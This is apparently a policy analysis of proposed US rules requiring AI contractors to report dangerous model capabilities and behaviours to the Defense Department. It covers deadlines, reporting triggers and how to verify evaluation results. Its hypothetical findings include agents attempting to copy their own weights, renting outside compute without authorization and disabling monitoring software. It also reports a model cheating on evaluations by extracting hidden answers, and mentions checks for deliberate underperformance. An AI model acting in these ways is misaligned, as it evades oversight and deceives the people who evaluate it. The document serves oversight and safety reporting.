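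### Four hypothetical findings

The table applies the bill S. 4656 to four invented findings. In each case, the company supplies a frontier model to DoD and has not told DoD about the finding.

| Finding | Kind | Item in the bill | Deadline for an initial report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new version completes 14 of 20 attacks on a practice network; the version DoD uses completes none | Capability | F, increased capability for cyber offence | 7 days |
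| An agent doing routine maintenance tries to copy its own weights to an outside server, and an access control stops it | Behaviour, and a security incident | A, a model's own attempt to copy out weights | 72 hours |
| An agent told to fix a software fault opens an account with an outside cloud company and rents computing time | Behaviour, and an incident | F, unauthorized autonomous action | 7 days |
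| A new version scores 84% on a general reasoning benchmark, up from 71% | Capability | Probably none | None |

The practice-network result is fairly easy to classify. The researcher authorized the attacks, so no incident occurred, but the domain is on the list and the increase is large on any baseline DoD would care about. DoD would want the result before deciding whether to accept the new version. Her original result, one success in twenty, is harder to classify. The bill requires a report if a reasonable person would think a behaviour "likely to be material", so the company would not need to be certain. But if a leaked password explained the success, there might be no increase, and the company would have to investigate that possibility before the deadline.

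For the attempt to copy weights, the company could skip the questions about baseline, disclosure and DoD's decisions. Item A has no materiality test for a model's own attempt and no exemption for earlier disclosure, and the attempt counts even if it fails. If the model tried again a month later, the company would have to report that too. In a press release, Senator Gillibrand's office describes the 72-hour duty as covering security incidents and gives theft of model weights as the only example. Someone who relied on that summary might put a failed attempt by the model in the seven-day group.

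Tests of this behaviour are harder to classify. If a model tried to copy a dummy file that a researcher had labelled as weights, item A would probably not apply, because the file contained no real weights. The company would then have to consider item F and its seven-day deadline. If the researcher had instructed the model to copy real weights, the attempt would hardly be autonomous. Moran's draft is more lenient, because it appears to exclude attempts confined to a testing environment.

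The agent that rented computing time also acted autonomously and without permission, but the company would have seven days to report it. The shorter deadline depends on what the model tried to reach, rather than on how independently it acted. A plausible reason is that nobody can recall weights once they have left the company's systems, so DoD might need to respond within hours. But the rule could produce odd results, such as treating a clumsy attempt to reach the weights, blocked within a second, as more urgent than a successful attack on a hospital's computers.

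One extra fact could move the third finding into the 72-hour group. If the agent had entered a server without permission and that server held a copy of a model's weights, item A would apply even if the agent had done nothing with them. If the agent had switched off the software that monitored it, item D would apply, which covers unauthorized alteration of monitoring systems. The investigators should therefore find out immediately which machines the agent entered and what it changed. By contrast, an agent that saves a file in the wrong folder has technically acted without authorization, but no reasonable person would find that materially concerning.

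The reasoning benchmark result does not meet the domain requirement. A better score on general science and logic questions may make the model more useful to DoD, but it does not by itself show any of the abilities listed in item F or a significant risk to national security. The company should still check each part of the score. If most of the gain came from questions on planning laboratory work with dangerous viruses, or from tasks in which the model improved other AI systems, that part might be reportable. A large general gain is also a good reason to repeat the cyber and weapons tests, because the old results may no longer apply. Even if S. 4656 did not require a report, the company could bring up the score at its next briefing under the 2025 agreements.

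### Broad definitions, lists and official examples

A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* defined an AI incident very broadly, as any event in which a system operated outside its approved safety, legal or mission guardrails, or in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The law firm Wiley Rein objected in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that the draft's definitions were "incredibly broad" and included harms that the draft did not define. The firm suggested that contractors might become more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government.

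That would be a loss, because sharing a model early is one of the best ways for DoD to learn what it can do. A broad definition can also overwhelm the people who read the reports. Suppose a company's monitoring flags 2,000 sessions a month in which an agent strayed outside its instructions, and four of them matter. Officials who spent half an hour on each report would need 1,000 hours a month to find the four, which is full-time work for more than six people.

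A broad definition can also fail to cover capabilities. The House draft requires "an event". The researcher's model attacked a practice network with her permission, so it stayed within its guardrails and could not foreseeably have harmed anyone. The draft would probably cover many trivial errors by AI office assistants but not her result.

Moran's draft lists reportable capabilities, most of which count only if they could pose serious risks. It exempts behaviour that appears only in an evaluation designed to provoke it, provided that the model is not in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in production. The list gives a company a better idea of where to look than the word "harm" does. However, its qualifying phrases leave some uncertainty, because staff would have to judge whether a cyber skill had reached a dangerous "scale, speed, or level of sophistication".

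Lists also omit capabilities that their drafters did not foresee. Suppose a company discovers that its model is very good at persuading soldiers to reveal where their units are. Moran's draft does not list persuasion, so the company would not have to report the finding until the Secretary of Commerce added it by formal rule, which can take many months. S. 4656 does not name persuasion either, but its general wording about risks to DoD's operations and personnel would cover the finding immediately.

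The combination of named subjects and general wording in S. 4656 is therefore the better design for early warning. Companies can see from the named subjects what to test for, and the general wording covers unexpected findings. However, companies will often be unsure whether a particular result is material, so much would depend on the examples in DoD's guidance.

Examples would help most with familiar tests in the named domains. A good example would describe the increase since the last disclosure, the target's defences and the amount of human help. An example tied to a particular benchmark score would soon be out of date, and the bill requires updates only "as appropriate", with no schedule. DoD should also include examples of findings that companies need not report, such as the reasoning score. The bill does not require them, but they would do the most to reduce unnecessary reports.

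A company could not safely rely on the guidance's examples alone, however good they were, because the "reasonable person" test also applies. It would have to report any finding that matched an example, and might also have to report one that matched none. The examples also cannot cover capabilities that nobody has imagined. For those findings, DoD would need to name an official whom a company could call for a quick answer. The bill allows the guidance to include this but does not require it.

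## When the reporting deadline starts

A report's due date depends on how long the company has to report and on the trigger, the event that starts that period. The deadlines proposed for AI contractors range from 72 hours to seven days, but the choice of trigger can move the due date by weeks, because a company may need that long to get from a strange test result to a formal decision about it.

### Four possible triggers

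The deadline could start as early as when anyone at the company first sees evidence of a finding, however weak. The British cyber clause, DEFCON 658, comes close to this by requiring a contractor to notify the Ministry of Defence as soon as it believes an incident may have occurred.

A reporting period triggered by reasonable belief starts somewhat later, when the evidence would persuade a sensible person with the right expertise that the finding is probably real, even though that person could still be wrong.

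Discovery is the most common trigger in the rules and the hardest to date. A company can argue that it discovered a capability only when its tests confirmed it, because until then the capability might not have existed. An official can reply that the company discovered it on the day the model first showed the capability.

Formal determination is the latest trigger. The period starts when someone with authority, often a committee, decides that the finding meets the legal test.

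Suppose the researcher's model reaches the last server on day 0. On day 3 she rebuilds the practice network and the model reaches the last server again. On day 12 a separate team confirms that no leaked password or other fault explains the result, and on day 20 the company's managers decide that it is reportable. The table uses day 12 as the date of discovery, in line with the company's view.

| Trigger | Event in the example | Period starts | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 7-day rule |
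|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | Model reaches the last server | Day 0 | Day 3 | Day 7 |
| Reasonable belief | Result repeated on a rebuilt network | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 10 |
| Discovery, meaning confirmed knowledge | Separate team rules out faults | Day 12 | Day 15 | Day 19 |
| Formal determination | Managers decide it is reportable | Day 20 | Day 23 | Day 27 |

If formal determination comes 20 days after the first sign, a 72-hour rule that starts at determination produces a report on day 23, 16 days later than a seven-day rule that starts at the first sign. A legislator who wants early warning would therefore gain little by cutting the deadline from seven days to three without changing when it starts.

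The later triggers also give the company control over the due date. If confirmation took 24 days instead of 12, the due dates in the top two rows would stay the same, but those in the bottom two would be 12 days later.

### How the two Senate bills word the trigger

The difference in wording between S. 4656 and S. 5601 would matter a great deal if Congress enacted either. Under S. 4656, the seven-day reporting period starts when the contractor discovers a behaviour that DoD's guidance specifies, or one that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. It starts even if the company has not decided whether the behaviour is material. In the example, the period would probably start on day 3, when the repeated result made a real capability likely, and the report would be due on day 10.

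DoD could argue that the deadline starts on day 0, because the model copied the file that day, whatever the explanation. That argument would be stronger if the guidance named unaided movement through a network as a reportable behaviour, since nobody would then have to judge whether the behaviour was material. A cautious company would aim for day 7.

The U.S. Senate text starts the seven-day period only when the contractor discovers "a behavior", but the period also applies to vulnerabilities under item E. Some of these, such as a flaw in a login system, are not behaviours of the model. The drafters presumably meant the period to start when the contractor discovers the flaw, and DoD could confirm this in its guidance.

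For theft of model weights, the bill starts the deadline at "discovery", but its standard is closer to reasonable belief. Item A includes credible evidence of an attempted theft, so the 72 hours would start when the company found such evidence, even if it could not yet tell whether the attempt had succeeded.

S. 4656 also leaves open how the deadline applies to findings made before the reporting duty began. Suppose a company discovers a new cyber skill in its model in January, DoD adds the reporting clause to the company's contract in March, and the guidance names that skill in April. A seven-day deadline counted from the discovery would have passed before the duty existed. The company should review its unreported findings when the clause enters its contract, and again whenever DoD issues or updates the guidance. Reporting within seven days of each of those dates would be hard to criticize.

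The seven-day deadline in S. 5601 appears to start later. According to Vincent, large contractors would have to report worrying model conduct within seven days of "discovering the issue is material". Under that wording, the seven days would start only once the company knew both what the model did and that it mattered. The company could reasonably argue that it did not know the result mattered until the separate team had ruled out a leaked password, which would make the report due on day 19. If company policy left it to a committee to decide materiality, the report might not be due until day 27.

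This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The more carefully a company checks a result, the later its deadline falls, and a company that never asks whether a result is material might never start the period. The wording does have a legitimate purpose, which is to spare DoD reports of results that don't hold up when checked again.

Vincent was paraphrasing the bill, and its exact wording could change when the deadline starts. For example, if the period started when the company "knew or should have known" that an issue was material, the company couldn't delay the deadline through a slow committee review. The bill's 72-hour duty might also apply sooner, because the acute risks that The Vanguard USA mentions could include an alarming result that nobody had finished checking.

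DoD could also use the regulations that S. 5601 would require to limit the delay. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, faced the same difficulty in 2023 when it adopted a rule on disclosing cyber incidents to investors. The rule gave companies four business days to disclose an incident after determining that it was material, but also required them to make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. That phrase is vague, but a company that let a serious result wait a month for a committee meeting would have trouble satisfying it.

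### Sixty days to evaluate a nuclear defect

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives companies far longer to check a problem than either bill would. Its rule, eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), is part 21 of title 10 of the federal code and applies to nuclear operators and suppliers of safety components. The process starts with a deviation, which is a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract or an approved design. The company must then evaluate whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard, which the rule defines as a major reduction in the protection of the public.

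The company must finish this evaluation as soon as practicable and within 60 days of discovery. If it cannot, it must send the NRC an interim report that describes the deviation and says when the evaluation will be complete. Once an evaluation finds a defect, staff have five working days to tell a director or responsible officer, who then has two days to give the NRC a first notice. A company that used all the time available could take about 69 days from discovery to first notice.

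Part 21 defines "discovery" as the completion of the document that first identifies the deviation. This avoids most arguments about what the company knew, because an inspector can check the date on a document more easily than what an engineer knew at the time. However, an engineer can delay the deadline by putting off the paperwork. Quality rules require nuclear suppliers to record such problems, but a researcher at an AI company may have no duty to write anything down. If DoD copied this definition, it would also have to require prompt records of surprising results.

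The NRC evidently still thinks the approach works, since it put the same 60-day period and interim report into part 53, its new licensing rules for reactors (eCFR). Part 21 itself may change again. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) lists it among the parts that a planned rule on microreactors would affect.

The long evaluation period rests on several assumptions, including that most deviations are harmless, so reporting every one immediately would make the serious ones harder to notice. A false alarm can also be very expensive if it leads an operator to shut down a reactor. Delay is tolerable partly because reactors have backup safety systems and separate rules require operators to report emergencies within hours.

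The assumption about harmless results holds fairly well for AI, because many surprising test results come from faults in the test. The assumption about delay holds much less well. A 60-day period starting from OpenAI's 18 August statement about Astra would have ended on 17 October, more than six weeks after the company placed the model at its Critical level. A developer may even replace a model before a 60-day evaluation of it is complete.

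Nuclear evaluators also have an easier task, because a purchase contract specifies what a valve should do and they can measure any departure from it. Nobody writes a specification of everything a general-purpose model should be unable to do. Part 21 also mostly concerns components that a supplier has delivered, or designs that it has offered for approval or acceptance. A supplier that finds a flaw in an in-house prototype generally has nothing to report, while S. 4656 would cover an experimental model that never left the laboratory.

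The interim report is the most useful idea to borrow. An official who receives one learns that a company is investigating a problem and when to expect an answer. For AI, it would make more sense to require that notice when the investigation starts than after 60 days.

### Different triggers for different drug reactions

In US drug trials, the reporting deadline starts earlier for the most serious reactions. Under 21 CFR 312.32, the sponsor of a trial, usually a drug company, must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of an unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reaction within seven calendar days of first receiving the information. For other serious and unexpected suspected reactions, the sponsor has 15 calendar days from when it determines that the information qualifies for reporting.

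The 15-day rule also covers laboratory findings. If an animal test suggests a significant risk to people taking the drug, the sponsor must report it even if no patient has been hurt. Such a result is quite close to a capability finding because it shows what the drug could do. On the researcher's timeline, the 15 days would start with the managers' decision on day 20 and end on day 35. Under the seven-day rule, the report would be due on day 7.

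The seven-day rule reflects the risk that other patients taking the same drug could die while the sponsor investigates. The 15-day rule puts more weight on avoiding false alarms, because people in trials are often already ill and a single bad event may have nothing to do with the drug. FDA revised the rule in 2010 partly to reduce the number of individual reports that were too uninformative to interpret.

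DoD could start the reporting period at the first sign of dangerous behaviour if the model is in daily use on military networks, and at a later point if it is an unreleased laboratory version. This would follow the distinction between a drug that patients are already taking and one still in animal tests. S. 4656 varies its deadlines by the kind of event but not by whether DoD uses the model.

### Reasonable belief in the cyber law

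Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, the reporting deadline starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The Act covers companies in fields such as energy, transport and health care. LexLeader's *Mandatory Cyber Reporting in Omnibus Bill*, a short news item written before the bill became law, gives the period as 72 hours for incidents and 24 hours for some ransom payments. The duty applies only through a rule issued by CISA, so a company should check the date and wording of the final rule before relying on it.

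When CISA proposed the rule in 2024, it accepted that a company might need a preliminary analysis before it could reasonably believe that a covered incident had occurred, but expected this to take hours rather than days in most cases. It also expected technical experts, not senior executives, to form the belief. Under that approach, the researcher's company might reach a reasonable belief even before day 3 if she could rebuild the practice network overnight.

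The law is based on two assumptions. The first is that delay is very harmful, because an intruder may still be inside the network and may be attacking other companies in the same way. The second is that a false alarm does relatively little harm, since the company can correct its report later. Both assumptions hold when a model's weights may have been stolen or when an agent has escaped from its test environment. For a finding in a sealed laboratory, waiting three more days would probably do little harm, but correcting an early report would still cause little trouble if officials treated it as provisional.

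### Institutional review of biological results

The US policy on dual-use biological research is the closest precedent in subject matter because it concerns dangerous results rather than accidents. Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm. For example, a scientist might find that changing a virus makes it spread more easily or resist treatment. The policy binds laboratories mainly through conditions on federal funding.

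Under the version the government issued for research institutions in 2014, a scientist referred such work to a review committee at the institution. The institution had 30 days from the committee's review to notify the funding agency. If the managers' decision on day 20 counted as the review, the government would hear about the researcher's result by day 50.

A broader policy issued in 2024 took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. A laboratory therefore has to ask its funding agency which version applies now, and anyone drafting an AI contract should check a deadline from either version before copying it.

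Local review before notification assumes that the material stays in one laboratory, that the institution can stop the experiment while the committee deliberates, and that experts close to the work can filter out false alarms better than an official in Washington. A developer with an unreleased model is in a similar position if it keeps the model away from customers and outside networks during the review. Once DoD is using the model, the developer can no longer contain the risk by stopping its own tests.

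### The trade-off for AI findings

Suppose a company gets 40 surprising results a year in domains that DoD cares about. Thirty disappear when staff repeat the test, as on day 3. Full investigations, like the one that ended on day 12, show that six of the remaining ten are real.

| Trigger | Reports per year | False alarms | Delay to each real finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | 40 | 34 | None |
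| Reasonable belief | 10 | 4 | 3 days |
| Confirmation | 6 | 0 | 12 days |

Waiting three days for a repeat removes 30 false alarms. Waiting another nine days removes only four more and delays six real findings. Real companies will have different numbers, but the pattern is plausible wherever a quick repeat catches most errors. This pattern favours starting the deadline at reasonable belief for most events, and at the first sign for a few, such as an attempt to copy weights, where three days could be too long.

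This would not work for a test that takes a month to repeat, such as a laboratory study of whether a model helps novices handle a virus. For such findings, a rule could require the company to send an initial report within, for example, seven days of the first sign, even if the repeat was still running.

### Whose knowledge counts

S. 4656 does not specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. It refers to what "the contractor" discovers, but a contractor is a company, and the people in it may learn of a result at different times. The researcher knew of the result on day 0, her team might have heard on day 1, and senior managers might not have heard until shortly before their decision on day 20.

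American courts generally treat a company as knowing what an employee knows if the information is material to the employee's job. The researcher's job is to test whether models can attack networks, so on that principle her company would know what she knew almost at once. The company would have a better argument that it did not know if the only employee who knew was a salesman who had overheard two engineers discussing the finding.

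Knowledge can also be spread across several people. One engineer may know that the model reached the last server, while another knows that nobody left a password on the network. Only someone who knew both facts would recognise a real capability. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and accepted that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. In 2010 another appeals court rejected that method of proving knowledge in a false claims case against a government contractor. The law is uncertain, so a company should not count on its own poor communication as a defence.

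Regulators differ on when the deadline starts. The federal rule on breaches of health records treats an organization as knowing what any member of its workforce knows, except the person who committed the breach. It also counts what the organization would have known with reasonable diligence. This approach sets the earliest start date and gives managers a strong reason to make sure staff speak up.

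Part 21 requires directors and responsible officers, such as a president or vice-president, to notify the NRC. On its own, this rule would give executives a reason to stay ignorant. To limit that problem, the NRC requires companies to have evaluation procedures and to post the rules where employees can see them. It also lets people report suspected defects directly and protects their identities as far as the law permits. Officers who knowingly fail to notify the commission personally face civil penalties, according to the NRC's *3150-0035 Reporting of Defects + Noncompliance Revised Supporting Statement*.

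The health-records approach is the better model for evaluation staff at AI contractors, because these staff are usually the first to see a finding and the most able to understand it. Applying it to everyone would be harsh in a company with thousands of employees, most of whom could not tell a dangerous result from an ordinary one. DoD could say in its guidance that the period starts when the relevant facts reach anyone whose duties include testing, securing or overseeing models.

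Automated testing can record a finding days before anyone reads it, a delay the older rules did not have to address. If the software scoring an evaluation flags a successful attack on Saturday morning and nobody reads the log until Tuesday, the company "discovers" the attack on Tuesday in the ordinary sense of the word. Under a reasonable diligence standard, however, it might be treated as having known on Saturday. A company that leaves its riskiest tests running unattended should have the scoring software alert someone on duty.

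Engineers whom OpenAI places with military units are a harder case, because what one of them sees could start the company's deadline before she is allowed to tell her managers. S. 4656 does not require disclosures that would breach the rules on classified information, so the company would need a cleared employee who could send the report through a classified channel. It would have to name that person before there was a finding to report, because arranging a clearance takes much longer than seven days.

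Every report under S. 4656 would have to give the date or approximate period of discovery, as far as the company knew it. DoD could compare that date with the test logs, so the company should record the date and hour of the first sign, the repeat, the confirmation and the decision, with the name of each person who learned of the result. The hour matters because the shorter deadline is 72 hours. If that period starts at 4 p.m. on a Friday, it ends at 4 p.m. on Monday, because nothing in the bill excludes weekends.

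## Verifying a finding before the deadline

A cautious company would send DoD an initial report on the researcher's result by day 7, but the separate team looking for faults in her test does not finish until day 12. The company will probably have to report before it knows whether the model really broke through the practice network. It can still learn a lot in a week if it starts with the quick checks most likely to change its conclusion. Staff who know how tests of AI models usually go wrong can choose these checks more easily.

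### Tests that overstate what a model can do

A model's training text may contain solutions to public tests, so the model can recall an answer that it could not have worked out. OpenAI worried about this with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about. These two attacks are better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra can hardly have memorized an attack on a flaw that nobody had published.

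Answers can also leak into the test environment, like the password that the researcher's colleague may have left behind. Scoring software can be wrong too. Suppose the researcher's software records a success whenever the marked file appears on the model's own machine. If an earlier run left a copy there, the software would record a success even if the model never left its own machine. She could prevent this by putting a new random string in the file before each run and requiring the model to return that string.

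Cheating by the model is harder to deal with, because staff have to decide how to count it. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit organization that tests frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

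| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the usual method put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Counting the cheating as success makes the estimate more than 20 times higher. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to reach a rougher conclusion, that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. A company with a deadline can do the same. Even if it cannot measure a capability precisely, it may be able to tell DoD whether the new model is significantly more capable than the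 old one.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense when the aim is to measure a skill, but a company that does this when deciding what to report could miss a relevant finding. A model that breaks into the scoring system has shown that it will get around safeguards, which S. 4656 lists separately, even though it has not shown that it can do the task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a different problem with Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models took over the network in every completed run. But a badly configured router let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer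 machines, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains.

AISI kept the result but described the models as having started from a position of "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got in. The result is still strong evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but weak evidence that they can enter one from outside. A fault in a test often narrows what a result shows without invalidating it, so staff should ask what the result still shows before they discard it. Real networks also have badly configured routers, and noticing one is part of an attacker's skill.

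### Tests that understate what a model can do

Errors that make a model look less capable than it is get less attention because nobody investigates an unremarkable score. They matter just as much for reporting, since a company that underestimates its model will have nothing to report.

A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that passes it information, gives it tools and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from September. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, Astra's best score was 62.7%. With a harness that also preserved the model's private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, its best score was 99.9%. Even with the reasoning setting turned off,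 Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness.

OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Developers have an interest in explaining away low scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

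According to ARC Prize, the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. When a capability is dangerous, DoD would mostly want the second measurement, because an attacker would use whichever harness worked best. But a company measuring an increase has to use the same harness for both models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the increase was about 55 points instead of 92. That is still very large, but in another case mixing harnesses could make a routine improvement look like an emergency.

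Testers can also stop too early. AISI limits some of its cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over several years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit and a simple harness understate what the models can do. AISI allows 100 million tokens in tests on its simulated networks, and expects that recent models would do better with more.

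A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. A company that had told DoD in April that its model could not attack industrial equipment would have needed to correct that within weeks.

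Finally, a model may perform below its ability in a test. A released model often refuses to attack a network, so AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without the usual restrictions. A model could also recognize a test and underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it also uncovered many cases of cheating.

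### One success and a success rate

One authentic success proves that a model can do something under the conditions of the test. If the researcher establishes that her model worked out the whole attack, its 19 failures do not weaken that conclusion. But she needs many runs to estimate how often it succeeds, for example to claim that it does so 5% of the time.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds at a task. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers AISI's April test, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. This gives an estimated success rate of 30%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. The method used to calculate the interval captures the true rate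 at least 95% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other results.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval (exact binomial) |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's model: 1 in 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| Any model that fails every time: 0 in 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, April, on The Last Ones: 3 in 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones: 6 in 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
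| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy: 12 in 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

Comparing two models takes even more runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in AISI's April test, never completed the attack in its ten attempts. If the two models were equally good, the three successes among the 20 runs would all belong to the same model about 21% of the time. This is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, which scientists conventionally want below 5%. With ten runs each, a new model would have to succeed at least five times to meet that threshold if the old one never succeeded.

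That does not make the improvement doubtful in practice. The three successes show that Mythos Preview could complete the attack, whatever Opus 4.6 could do. AISI also found that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The researcher has similar evidence, because the previous version of her model never got past the second machine. She should record how far every run got as well as whether it finished.

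Published scores sometimes blur the two claims. Irregular is a company that tests models' offensive cyber skills. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate of 59% on one set of tasks, up from 27% for Sol, but for another set it reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges "at least once". A model that succeeds 30% of the time and has five tries at each challenge will solve about 83% of challenges at least once. An "at least once" score is useful to a defender who wants to know what a patient attacker could achieve, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it for a success rate.

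More runs reduce the effect of chance but do not correct a fault that every run shares. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its runs that were not cut short. All 23 successes began with the same misconfigured router, so more runs with that router would not have shown what the models could do without it.

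### When an unconfirmed finding is worth reporting

A company can estimate the chance that a finding is real by combining how likely the capability seemed before the test with how often the test is wrong. As an invented example, suppose staff thought there was a 10% chance that a new model had a dangerous skill. Their test detects the skill in 90% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 20% of models that don't.

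In 1,000 such cases, the skill would be real in 100, and the test would detect 90 of those. The test would also be positive in 180 of the 900 cases without the skill. Of these 270 positive results, 90 (33%) would be real. If staff then repeated the test independently for all 270, it would be positive again for 81 of the 90 real cases and 36 of the 180 false ones. The probability that the skill is real would rise to 69% after a positive repeat and fall to about 6% after a negative one.

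Whether 33% is enough to justify a report depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If failing to warn DoD about a real capability does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, reporting does less harm on average whenever the probability that the capability is real is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The probability is well above that after a single positive result, and slightly below it after a positive result followed by a negative repeat.

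This rule leaves out several things, including the option to wait and learn more, because it only compares reporting now with never reporting. In the example, the company's estimate before the test was 10%, which is already above 9%, so a company following the rule literally would have reported a skill that it had only imagined.

If the company reports all of the same 270 cases immediately, it raises 180 false alarms and misses no real capabilities. If it waits three days and reports only those with a positive repeat, it raises 36 false alarms and misses nine real capabilities. If each miss counts as ten false alarms, waiting reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 180 false alarms to 126. But DoD hears about the other 81 real capabilities three days late, so waiting is better only if each delay does less than two-thirds (54/81) as much harm as a false alarm. That could easily be true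 of an experimental model in a sealed laboratory, but it is much less likely to be true of a model that DoD is using.

If DoD treats an initial report as provisional, and this halves the harm of a false alarm, reporting everything immediately would cause 90 units of harm. Waiting would cause 108, even before counting the delay. In this example, waiting no longer has an advantage if the reader takes the word "unverified" seriously.

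The rule also assumes that one false alarm has no effect on the next report. Findings at the 9% threshold are false ten times out of eleven, and an official who received many of them would soon stop reading carefully. If officials ignored half of all reports, each report would prevent only half as much harm on average, and the threshold would rise to about 17%. This would also hurt other companies, since the same officials read their reports.

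The result also depends on the starting estimate. If staff had put the chance of the skill being present at 1% instead of 10%, a positive test would have raised it to only about 4%, and the company would have kept quiet. Experts can be far too confident in such estimates. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A company should therefore try the calculation with several starting estimates and be suspicious of a decision that depends on a very low one.

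If a contract or statute requires a report, the company has to send it, even if it calculates that not reporting would be better. The calculation is most useful for voluntary reports and for deciding which of several findings to investigate first.

### A seven-day plan

The plan below is for a finding with a seven-day deadline and counts from day 0, the earliest date the seven days could start. For a finding with a 72-hour deadline, such as a model's attempt to copy its own weights, the company should preserve the evidence, check that the event happened, and report without waiting for a repeat.

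On day 0, staff should save everything before anyone cleans up the practice network, because a colleague who deletes a stray password would destroy the best evidence for an innocent explanation. They need the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, the harness settings, the token limit, the scoring software, and a copy of every machine on the network. They should also keep the records of all 20 runs, because without the 19 failures nobody could work out a success rate or see whether other runs nearly succeeded.

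On day 1, one person who knows network attacks should check that the success is authentic. They should read the successful run from beginning to end and note where the model got each password and each piece of access. If a password came from a file that does not belong on the network, that is a likely fault. If the model cracked the password or exploited a flaw, the success is probably authentic. This person should also check whether the model touched the scoring system and whether it started where the test plan said it would.

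The company can test a suspected leak by giving the previous version of the model the same network with the password still in place. If the old model now reaches the last server, the leak probably explains the result. If it still stops at the second machine, the password alone was not enough, and the new model has probably gained some skill.

**On days 2 to 5, staff should repeat the test.** They should rebuild the network with new passwords and decide in advance how many runs to do, because otherwise they may be tempted to stop at the first success or continue until they get the result they hoped for. They should run the old version under the same conditions for comparison. Attempts to draw out more ability, with a better harness or more tokens, are also worth making, but staff should count them separately because including them would make the success rate meaningless.

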